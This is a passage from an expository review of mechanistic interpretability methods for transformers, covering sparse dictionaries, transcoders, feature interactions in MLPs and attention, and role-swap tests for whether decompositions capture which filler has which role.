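# Methods for decomposing the interactions between features in neural networks

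## Features, sparse dictionaries and how transformer layers combine them

Large language models are neural networks of a type called the transformer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal activity to try to explain how it computes its outputs. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, which represents the activity at one point in the network as a short list of active features, such as "dog", "French text" or "a date". In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that dictionaries describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what effect they have later. A list also omits structure. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same elements, so listing them does not show who bit whom. Several families of methods now try to recover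 how features act on one another, and some recover much more than others.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which is designed for users' own devices, has 52 layers and a stream of 6,656 dimensions.

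Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each token position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream x with a weight vector w and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

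Most current models use a gated version of this. A gated neuron takes two dot products and multiplies them:

neuron strength = φ(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are two weight vectors and φ is a nonlinear function. The usual choice is SwiGLU, one of the variants in Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Muse Glimmer has 19,968 such neurons in every layer. Leaving out φ altogether gives a bilinear layer, in which each neuron is a plain product of two dot products.

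Attention heads move information between token positions. For the current token t, a head computes a query vector from the stream x_t. For each token s up to and including t, it computes a key vector and a value vector from x_s. The dot product of the query and each key is the attention score for that token. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with those weights and projects the result back into the stream at t.

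Elhage and colleagues regroup these steps into two circuits. The QK (query-key) circuit is the matrix B = W_QᵀW_K, and it determines where the head attends, since the score is x_tᵀBx_s. The OV (output-value) circuit is the matrix W_OW_V, and it determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. An analyst can record the attention weights from one run and treat them as constants, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention pattern. In the one-layer, attention-only models they analyzed first, this makes the output a linear function of the tokens. Freezing greatly simplifies the analysis, but it leaves out why the attention weights have the values they do.

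### Features and the dictionaries that find them

The idea behind sparse dictionaries is that the stream at one position is a weighted sum of meaningful directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the idealised form:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed unit vector, and each a is a number measuring how strongly that direction is active on the current input. A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is such a direction together with its number. There may be far more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The dot product of x with v₁ still gives roughly a₁ because only a few features are active at a time and their directions are nearly at right angles. Researchers disagree about what a feature is beyond this. Wattenberg and Viégas find it most helpful to think of a feature as a unit of data that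 is useful for future computations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns these directions without human labels. Its encoder turns x into a long vector z of feature strengths, and its decoder reconstructs x by adding up the corresponding directions, weighted by their strengths. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping most of z at zero. Early SAEs kept z sparse with an L1 penalty on the total size of the strengths, but this penalty also shrinks the strengths that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a TopK rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule so that k holds on average over a batch of inputs, which allows a complicated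 input to use more features than a simple one.

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, so the dictionary missed a lot of information that the network uses. Accurate reconstruction would also have been weak evidence that the dictionary had captured the network's structure. As they point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

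A transcoder describes what an MLP does to a vector, whereas an SAE describes the vector itself. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but train the transcoder to predict the MLP's output from its input, so that a wide layer with few active features can replace a narrow layer with many active neurons. A cross-layer variant, described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

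The Jacobian of a function is the table of its first derivatives. The entry in row i and column j measures how much output i changes when input j changes slightly. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and take the Jacobian between their features. Each entry then links one input feature to one output feature.

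Jacobians can also be used to check transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from transcoder features that copy a single neuron of the original MLP, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05. So a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output fairly well and still respond quite differently to changes in the input. Any claim about how features act on each other depends on those responses. They compared only first derivatives and did not test interventions on the features, so transcoders might do better on other tests.

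### Co-occurrence, interaction and binding

Features can stand in three grades of relation:

- **Co-occurrence:** two features are active on the same input, whatever they do there.
- **Interaction:** the effect of one feature on some output depends on the value of another.
- **Binding:** the network represents which filler stands in which role, in a form that later computation can use. In "the dog bit the man", the roles are biter and bitten, and the fillers are the dog and the man.

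A dictionary might have features for "dog", "bite" and "man", with strengths d, b and m that are either 0 or 1. All three are 1 for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A later layer might compute the following three outputs.

| Output | Rule | "The dog bit the man" | "The man bit the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mammals mentioned | d + m | 2 | 2 |
| Relevance of rabies | d × b | 1 | 1 |
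| The victim is human | no rule in d, b and m | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, "dog" and "man" co-occur without interacting, because adding a dog raises the count by one whether or not there is a man. In the second row, "dog" and "bite" interact, because a dog makes rabies relevant only if there is a bite. The rule gives the same answer for both sentences, so this interaction involves no binding. The third output does require binding, and no formula in d, b and m can produce it, because all three numbers are the same in both sentences.

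The second row also shows a limit of the Jacobian. The derivative of d × b with respect to d is b, which equals 1 in both sentences, and the derivative of the sum d + b is also 1. One Jacobian from one input is therefore not enough to distinguish an interaction from addition. The analyst has to check whether the entry changes when b changes, or take the second derivative.

The grades do not form a strict hierarchy. A network's weights can contain an interaction between two features that never appear together in real text. Binding does not require multiplication, because a network could have separate directions for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten", or attach matching identifiers to a filler and its role, and add these to the residual stream as it does other features.

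A plain sum of unmarked features cannot represent which feature plays which role. The vector v_dog + v_bite + v_man is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so anything the network computes from that vector alone is also the same for both sentences. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

Real transformers can avoid this problem because the words sit at separate token positions and attention can mark what it copies. But if the only active dictionary features are "dog", "bite" and "man", the analysis still describes the two sentences identically, even where the network distinguishes them.

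### Where the network multiplies features

Interactions need some operation beyond addition, and a transformer has two main places for it. One is the MLP. Putting the sum of features into a bilinear neuron gives

(g·x)(u·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (g·vᵢ)(u·vⱼ)

so every pair of features has a coefficient, which depends only on the weights and the feature directions. Both factors contain the same vector x. The product of "dog" and "man" is therefore the same number as the product of "man" and "dog", and the neuron cannot treat the two orders differently.

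SwiGLU neurons come close to this formula when they are strongly active. Their φ multiplies its input by a factor that approaches 1 for large positive values, so the result is nearly the plain product. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise treat gated neurons as approximately bilinear at high activation. Older ungated MLPs also produce interactions, though they contain no explicit product. For example, when each strength is either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(d + b − 1) gives exactly the rabies rule.

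The other place is the attention score, which multiplies one token's vector with another's:

score(t, s) = x_tᵀBx_s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t) aⱼ(s) vᵢᵀBvⱼ

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this double sum for SAE features, with some extra bias terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of B is at most the dimension of the head, which is 128 in Muse Glimmer against a stream of 6,656, so a head can compare tokens only along a small number of directions. Because the two vectors differ, order matters, and "dog" at the current token with "man" at an earlier one has a separate coefficient from the reverse. This makes attention a more promising place than the MLP to look for role information. The asymmetry is not yet a binding, though, because the token that attends and the token it attends to need not correspond to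 biter and bitten.

Elhage and colleagues found an example of this limitation in trained weights. A head in a one-layer model can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), and its OV circuit links "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), but nothing in the head links the current word to the next one. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues describe their examples as slightly cherry-picked but very common in the weights.

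Softmax and layer normalisation are also smaller sources of interaction. Softmax makes the weight on each token depend on the scores of all the others, and layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by a measure of its size. Analysts often hold these factors constant.

The methods divide roughly into those for the MLP and those for attention scores. For the MLP, Pearce and colleagues read the pair coefficients directly from the weights of bilinear layers, while Farnik and colleagues train their dictionaries so that each output feature depends on few input features. Second-order attribution is less tied to one part of the network, since it measures how one internal feature changes the effect of another through whatever layers lie between them. For attention scores, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains where a head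 attends in terms of pairs of features, and the contrastive-covariance method looks directly for the relevant subspaces. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one feature on another for a single prompt, omit the attention product when they freeze the attention pattern.

Two approaches belong in neither place. *PolySAE* (2026) adds product terms to the dictionary's decoder, so it describes how features combine within one activation, not what any layer computes. Work on relations as linear maps fits a single matrix that takes one entity's representation to another's across many layers.

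## How a network could store which filler has which role

A network that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" must have different activations for the two sentences. Wattenberg and Viégas survey the forms this difference could take and sort most of them into three classes. The network could transform each filler with a matrix that depends on its role, multiply vectors together, or link fillers at separate tokens. Which of these it uses matters for interpretability because it affects which features a dictionary would contain. Their arguments are conjectural and often assume idealised random features, but experiments on trained models provide evidence relevant to all three classes.

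### Adding transformed fillers

Let x describe the biter and y the bitten party. Since the plain sum x + y loses the roles, additive matrix binding applies a different fixed matrix to each vector first:

r = Ax + By

Wattenberg and Viégas take A and B to be random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. In a space with many dimensions, Av_dog and Bv_dog are then almost at right angles. A later layer can check whether the dog is the biter by taking the dot product of r with Av_dog. The result is close to 1 if the dog is the biter and close to 0 otherwise. However, the same space has to hold twice as many directions, so they interfere with each other more.

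Four dimensions are enough for a small example. Let v_dog = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v_man = (0, 1, 0, 0). A leaves every vector unchanged, and B swaps the first two coordinates with the last two.

| Sentence | x + y | Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A dictionary trained on many such vectors, with the biter and the bitten party varying independently, would find four features, one per coordinate: dog as biter, man as biter, dog as bitten and man as bitten. More generally, if x and y are independent sparse sums of m features, then r is a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular directions, Av₁ to Av_m and Bv₁ to Bv_m. SAEs are designed to recover such directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the resulting duplicates echo features.

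Nothing in the dictionary links "dog as biter" to "dog as bitten". Their directions are perpendicular, like those of unrelated concepts. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither depends on which features concern the same animal. A researcher might notice the connection by reading the texts that activate each feature, but would have to look for it. If the biter and the bitten don't vary independently, the dictionary may not even have separate features for them. For example, if dogs in the training text bite only men, and men are bitten only by dogs, one feature for the sum Av_dog + Bv_man is sparser than two.

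Echo features could also mislead someone who wants to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector. A linear classifier for toxic text might then detect the echo Av_toxic, which predicts toxicity well, even though the next word depends mostly on v_toxic itself. Subtracting the echo would have little effect on the next word.

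Attention heads do something close to additive binding, because a head adds its OV matrix times an earlier token's vector to the residual stream. The match is inexact because OV matrices have low rank and need not be far from the identity. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes an example in small transformers trained on mazes, where some first-layer heads build features for the connections between cells by multiplying the cells' token embeddings by their OV matrices. SAE features for the same connections point in similar directions to the resulting vectors, so the SAE's dictionary had learned "Av" vectors.

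The evidence for agent and patient roles in language models is less direct. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. At the end of the sentence, the classifiers identified the target noun's role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy across three models. But classifiers trained on two pairs of nouns scored only 28% on a third pair, where guessing gives 50%.

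Additive binding would explain most of this. Swapping the roles of doctor and nurse changes r by (A − B)(v_doctor − v_nurse), and this direction depends on the two nouns. A classifier that has learned it should therefore score about 50% on driver and passenger. The actual score was below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing setup. Other forms of binding that mix filler and role in one vector would also fail to transfer, so the experiment does not distinguish additive binding from them.

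### Multiplying vectors

The outer product is another way to combine two vectors. It is the table of every product of an entry of x with an entry of y:

r = xyᵀ

Exchanging x and y transposes the table, so order matters. Recovering a filler is also easy, because multiplying by y gives ry = x(yᵀy) = ‖y‖²x, which is x up to a scale factor. The difficulty is size. For a stream of 6,656 dimensions the table has about 44 million entries. A network would need some projection π that squeezes it back into the stream, at the price of only approximate recovery. Writing x and y as sums of features with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ gives

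r = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

Each ordered pair of concepts now has its own direction, so m features can require up to m² directions. With 10,000 concepts, there are 100 million pairs. These pairs are also rare. If each concept fills each place once in 10,000 inputs, independently of the other place, a given pair appears once in 100 million inputs. There may be too few examples for a dictionary to learn it, even though the network represents it in the same way as the common pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas call such representations dark matter. They give the example of "inspiring architecture", where "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find while the combination is not.

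Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, avoid most of this growth. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as assigning a vector to each filler and each role, taking the outer product of each filler's vector with its role's vector, and adding up the products. "Dog bites man" becomes f_dog r_biterᵀ + f_man r_bittenᵀ. Each direction pairs one filler with one role, so the number of directions is at most the number of fillers times the number of roles.

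With a fixed set of roles, this is equivalent to additive matrix binding. Multiplying a filler by a fixed role vector and then projecting the result is a linear operation on the filler, so each role can be represented by one matrix. Evidence for either scheme is therefore also evidence for the other.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted such representations to sentences of the form "the chef will see the actor", with 77 occupations and five verbs. At the final period, the fit explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. The nearly 30,000 possible sentences use only 159 filler-role pairs. Zhang and McCoy constructed an SAE from the fit, with one feature per pair, and it explained 96% of the variance in the sentence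 vectors on average.

In the version used for interventions, filler vectors had 128 dimensions and there were only 82 words, so the model could give every filler-role pair an unrelated vector. A good fit therefore shows that a sentence's vector is close to a sum with one term per pair, but not that "chef as subject" and "chef as object" have anything in common. Zhang and McCoy provide better evidence that such pairs are related in an exploratory test. They left some pairs out of training, and the fitted model still approximated sentences containing them.

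The board game Othello allows a cleaner test of shared structure. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on the moves of 20 million games. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in its activations, one for each of three states (own piece, opponent's piece, empty) of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these directions with a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a map from the activations to the products of these vectors. The factored version read the board with 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters. An ordinary low-rank approximation of the 192 directions with the same number of parameters reached 85%. Changing a square's state through the factored version also changed the predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules require. Lee and colleagues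 do not claim that the network itself stores the board this way, and their method requires the researcher to specify the squares and states in advance.

### Linking fillers across tokens

A transformer need not pack a relation into one vector. It can leave the fillers at their own tokens and store a reference. A pointer is a record, at one token, of another token's position. A shared ID is a matching label that the network adds to both. (A relation may also hold because one token's vector is roughly a fixed linear function of the other's, which Wattenberg and Viégas call linear relational embedding.)

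Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for shared IDs. If a text places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, a model has to keep Alice with France. They propose that it adds a binding ID to each activation:

activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(1), activation at "France" = f′(France) + b′(1)

Bob and Thailand receive b(2) and b′(2). To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

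Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs in LLaMA-30B by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to exchange the IDs of the two countries. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Thailand's capital. Exchanging the names' IDs had the same effect. Exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The IDs also partly transferred between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the task's own IDs gave 88% accuracy, IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and IDs from short biographies gave 47%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

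Wattenberg and Viégas worry that a dictionary could miss such IDs. An ID only has to differ from the others in the same passage, so it could be effectively random from one passage to the next. In practice IDs are more regular, since otherwise averaging over samples would not have produced working ones. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes order, such as first or second, and showed that changing it changes which attribute the model retrieves. A dictionary might therefore learn a feature for "first pair". *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) points out that averaging may still miss part of the mechanism if models store some binding information nonlinearly or across several subspaces.

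*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses these ordering IDs. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what a character believes a container holds. The model uses what the paper calls a lookback, in which it copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may use later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model uses that content. An attention head matches the pointer to the address through its QK circuit and fetches the content through its OV circuit.

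Llama-3-70B-Instruct chains two lookbacks. It uses the ordering IDs of the character and the container to find the drink's ordering ID, then uses that ID to find the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues tested the second step in 80 cases by copying the last token's activations from one story into another. The receiving story contained coffee and beer, and its correct answer was coffee. The other story had the characters in reverse order and different drinks, and its correct answer was tea. After layer 56, the copied activations made the model answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, they made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the activations held an ordering ID, which the model used to find a drink in the receiving story.

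With longer lists, order is not enough. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways of retrieving an answer. To tell the three apart, they copied the last token's activations from one prompt into another. The source prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The receiving prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim.

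| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer in the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | The clause containing Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism exists because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a "Tim" token marked with "tea". It has to get a direct pointer to "Tim" from a later token.

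In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula combining all three mechanisms to Gemma 2 2B's answers. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that all answers were equally likely. The mix of mechanisms can also depend on training data. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of intervention and found that models trained only on text relied on position, while variants that also learned from images matched content.

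These experiments mostly show how models keep groups apart. In "the dog bit the man", both fillers belong to the same group, so a shared ID would link them to one event without showing which one bit. This problem doesn't arise in the capitals task, because one filler is a person and the other a country. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to role binding, because it uses family relations in which every filler is a name. When the activations for Eve from another prompt replaced those for Beth, whose mother was Alice, models gave Alice as Eve's mother, not Daisy, who was Eve's mother in that other prompt. The place in the family therefore stayed the same when the filler changed.

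### What each form requires of a decomposition

For additive binding, a decomposition has to supply the matrix that carries each feature to its echo, which is BA⁻¹ when A is invertible. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that one linear transformation pairing up a large number of features would be strong evidence. The number has to be large because a matrix can fit any pairing of a few features. In the four-dimensional example, some matrix carries "dog as biter" to "man as bitten", even though the two are not echoes. The convincing test is to fit a matrix on some concepts and check whether it carries other concepts to their echoes.

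If a network stores each pair as a product of a filler and a role, the analysis should build features from factors that pairs share, so that it covers pairs too rare to have a feature of their own. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds a dictionary like this. It computes two short lists of strengths, p and q, and gives each feature the strength √(pᵢqⱼ), which is nonzero only if both parts are active. The formula doesn't make one list stand for fillers and the other for roles, so a researcher would have to test separately whether they do.

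If a network stores bindings as references, a decomposition must cover at least two tokens. Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange changed every ID but not the answers, so the binding lies in the match between IDs, not in the value of either one. Attention scores are the natural place to look for such matches, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds order and lexical information in the subspaces where queries and keys interact. However, one match may not explain the whole binding. In a chain of lookbacks, the head that fetches the word "coffee" matches only the drink's ordering ID, which an earlier head has already selected using the character and the container.

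A network may also not bind a filler to its role until a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend to compute a box's contents when a question mentions the box, rather than updating every box's contents as they process the text. An analysis of the tokens before the question could therefore find the individual events but no stored binding between the box and its current contents.

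## Role-swap tests for whether a decomposition captures a binding

Whichever of these forms a network uses, an analysis of its activations can miss the binding or mistake something simpler for it. A role-swap test is a way to check. It compares inputs that contain the same fillers and relation with the roles exchanged, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The full test has four steps:

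1. Build many pairs of sentences in which two fillers exchange roles.
2. Run the network on both sentences and decompose the activations at the same layer and token.
3. Compare the two codes, meaning the feature strengths or other quantities that the decomposition produces, and identify the part that supposedly holds the binding.
4. Change only that part in one sentence, return the result to the network, and see whether the answer to "Who was bitten?" changes from the man to the dog.

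Behavioural tests use only the model's answers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* cites one by Lewis and colleagues, who studied whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, binds attributes to objects. Such a test can show whether a model confuses two arrangements, but not which internal component lets it tell them apart.

### What a difference between the codes shows

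A difference between the codes for the two sentences is little evidence that a decomposition captures the binding, because any sufficiently accurate dictionary will produce one. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations for the two sentences. If each reconstruction is off by less than half the distance between h₁ and h₂, the two reconstructions must differ. A decoder always turns the same code into the same reconstruction, so the codes must differ as well. This holds whatever the features mean, so even a dictionary with a separate feature for every sentence would pass.

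Identical codes are more informative. If the activations differ but the codes are the same, the decomposition has lost the binding. This can happen even when reconstruction is good on average, because swapping the roles may change the activation much less than changing the words does.

The table compares four kinds of code. It assumes that the network itself distinguishes the two sentences.

| Code | Differs after the swap | Recognises the dog in both roles | Extends to unseen filler-role pairs | Can reverse the roles by an edit |
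|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per sentence | Yes | No | No | Only by replacing the whole code |
| Unmarked "dog", "bite", "man" | No | Yes | No | No |
| A separate feature for each filler-role pair | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fillers combined with shared roles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separate features for each filler-role pair distinguish the sentences, and an edit can swap those features, but as with echo features, nothing in the code connects them. To test for such a connection, a researcher has to leave some pairs out of the fitting and check whether the decomposition can predict them.

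### Interchange interventions

A common way to carry out the edit is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies the value of one internal component from the source run into the base run. The analysis has to say in advance what the network should then answer. If the component is a subspace of the activations and P is the orthogonal projection onto it, the new activation is

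h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base run. If the subspace is the whole space, this is ordinary activation patching, which replaces the entire vector.

The choice of source affects what the test can show. Suppose the base is "the dog bit the man" and the source is "the man bit the dog". Patching a subspace that contains the whole difference between their activations turns h_base into h_source. If the answer changes, the activation affects the answer, but the experiment has not isolated a role component.

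A source sentence with different fillers is more informative. In "the doctor was thanked by the nurse", the first noun is acted on. If a component records only which noun has which role, copying it from this sentence into "the dog bit the man" should make the network answer "the dog" when asked who was bitten. If the network answers "the doctor", the component also encodes the filler.

The wording of the question can also let a model answer correctly without using roles. Zhang and McCoy patched activations in pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the correct next word is "linguist", and the second had "actor" in place of "linguist". A model could get this right without knowing who did the seeing, because the linguist is the only person in the first sentence whom the second sentence hasn't already mentioned.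 "Who was bitten?" avoids this problem because it repeats neither noun.

Their experiment does show that a fitted filler-role code can predict the effect of patching. They used the code to calculate the change from one subject to another, instead of taking it from a second run of the model. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the calculated and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models. The experiment replaced a filler within one role and did not test exchanging roles.

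A successful edit also doesn't show that fillers and roles are separate factors. On OthelloGPT, Lee and colleagues compared edits that used the factored code of squares and states with edits that used a separate direction for each square-state pair. For 1,000 held-out positions, they counted wrong predictions about which moves would be legal. They tried a range of edit strengths for each position, which makes success easier for both methods. Both reduced the errors nearly to zero, even for edits that changed several squares at once. So the edits give no reason to prefer the factored description, though it needs fewer parameters.

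Some methods search for the subspace instead of taking it from a decomposition. Distributed alignment search, for example, optimizes the subspace so that interventions on it have the desired effect. Such a search could find a subspace that works only for the training nouns, so the final test should use nouns that weren't used in training.

### Controls and pass criteria

Swapping "dog" and "man" in an active sentence changes both their roles and their positions, so a component that records "dog is the second word" would look like a role component. Passive sentences separate role from position. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man comes first but the dog is still the biter. A role component should have the same value here as in "the dog bit the man", while a word-order component should have a value similar to its value in "the man bit the dog".

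Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, note that if passives are the only variation tested, a classifier could succeed by comparing the order of the nouns and checking for the word "by", without representing roles. They therefore add cleft sentences, such as "it was the man that the dog bit". Here the man comes first and is the one bitten, but there is no "by".

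Plausibility is another possible shortcut. Dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs, so a model could answer "the man" without using word order. Denning and colleagues use events about equally plausible either way, such as a lawyer saving an author. Asking about both versions of every pair also helps, since a model that always names the same person will then get exactly half the answers right.

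Token position can confound a role-swap test even when the analysis concerns only one noun. The activation at "dog" can contain information about "man" only in the swapped sentence, where "man" comes first, and this alone will make the two activations differ. Analysts can instead compare activations at a later token that both sentences share, such as the period, and choose nouns with the same number of tokens. Adding a neutral phrase at the start shifts the position of every token in the original sentence without changing the roles, so a component that represents role should keep its value.

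Finally, an edit may change the answer just because it disrupts the network. One control is to repeat the edit in random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, scaling each random edit up to the same length as the real one. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space contains only k/n of the squared length of a given difference. For ten dimensions in a 6,656-dimensional stream, that is 0.15%, so an unscaled random edit hardly changes anything. A stricter control is to run the same search with the role labels shuffled and edit the subspace it finds.

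A decomposition then passes if it meets the following criteria on fillers and sentence forms that were not part of the fitting:

- The dog has the same filler code as biter and as bitten, or a fixed rule converts one code into the other.
- The role code for "biter" is the same in active, passive and cleft sentences, and for fillers that the fitting never paired with that role.
- Exchanging only the roles reverses the answers to "Who bit?" and "Who was bitten?", leaves answers about the verb unchanged, and does this far more often than random edits of the same size.

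The test needs some adjustment for networks that store references. If a network uses binding IDs, the edit has to swap them at only one end of the reference. A decomposition may also fail the test because of the network itself. If a layer stores only word order, even an accurate decomposition of it will have no role component.

### How strongly activations reflect who did what

Linguists call roles such as agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on) thematic roles. Denning and colleagues looked for them in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, using versions trained only to predict words. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with its role-swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer". They measured the cosine similarity between activations at the final period or, in BERT,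 at a special token that stands for the whole sentence.

In all four models, the original was closer to the swapped sentence than to the passive with the same meaning. An estimated 77% to 91% of sentence sets would show this pattern in Llama 2, and at least 95% would in BERT. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they showed the opposite pattern, rating sentences with the same meaning as more similar than sentences with the same form.

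Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, so it could miss role information that occupies only a few dimensions. To look for such information, Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set used 12 sentence structures, including passives and clefts, and each structure appeared once with each assignment of roles. They trained classifiers on the difference between two sentences' activations to tell whether the same person was the giver in both. They used ten structures for training and the other two for testing.

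Most accuracies were below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were left out. These results don't rule out a role code. One classifier had to work for all 50 sets, and the direction that separates the two role assignments may depend on the nouns, as it seemed to for Dawlah and colleagues' classifiers. Denning and colleagues also mention that roles might be stored nonlinearly or at other tokens.

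Attention weights were more informative. The best head in BERT gave 79% accuracy, with little difference between similar and dissimilar structures. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient across most of the 12 structures. The attention analysis covered only BERT, because in the other models a word cannot attend to later words. The study included no interventions, so it is unknown whether BERT's predictions depend on this head's information about roles.

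The similarity results matter for sparse dictionaries trained to minimise squared error. If exchanging the roles moves an activation only slightly, leaving out the role information adds little to that error, so training may do little to make the dictionary represent the roles.

### Fitting fillers and roles to activations

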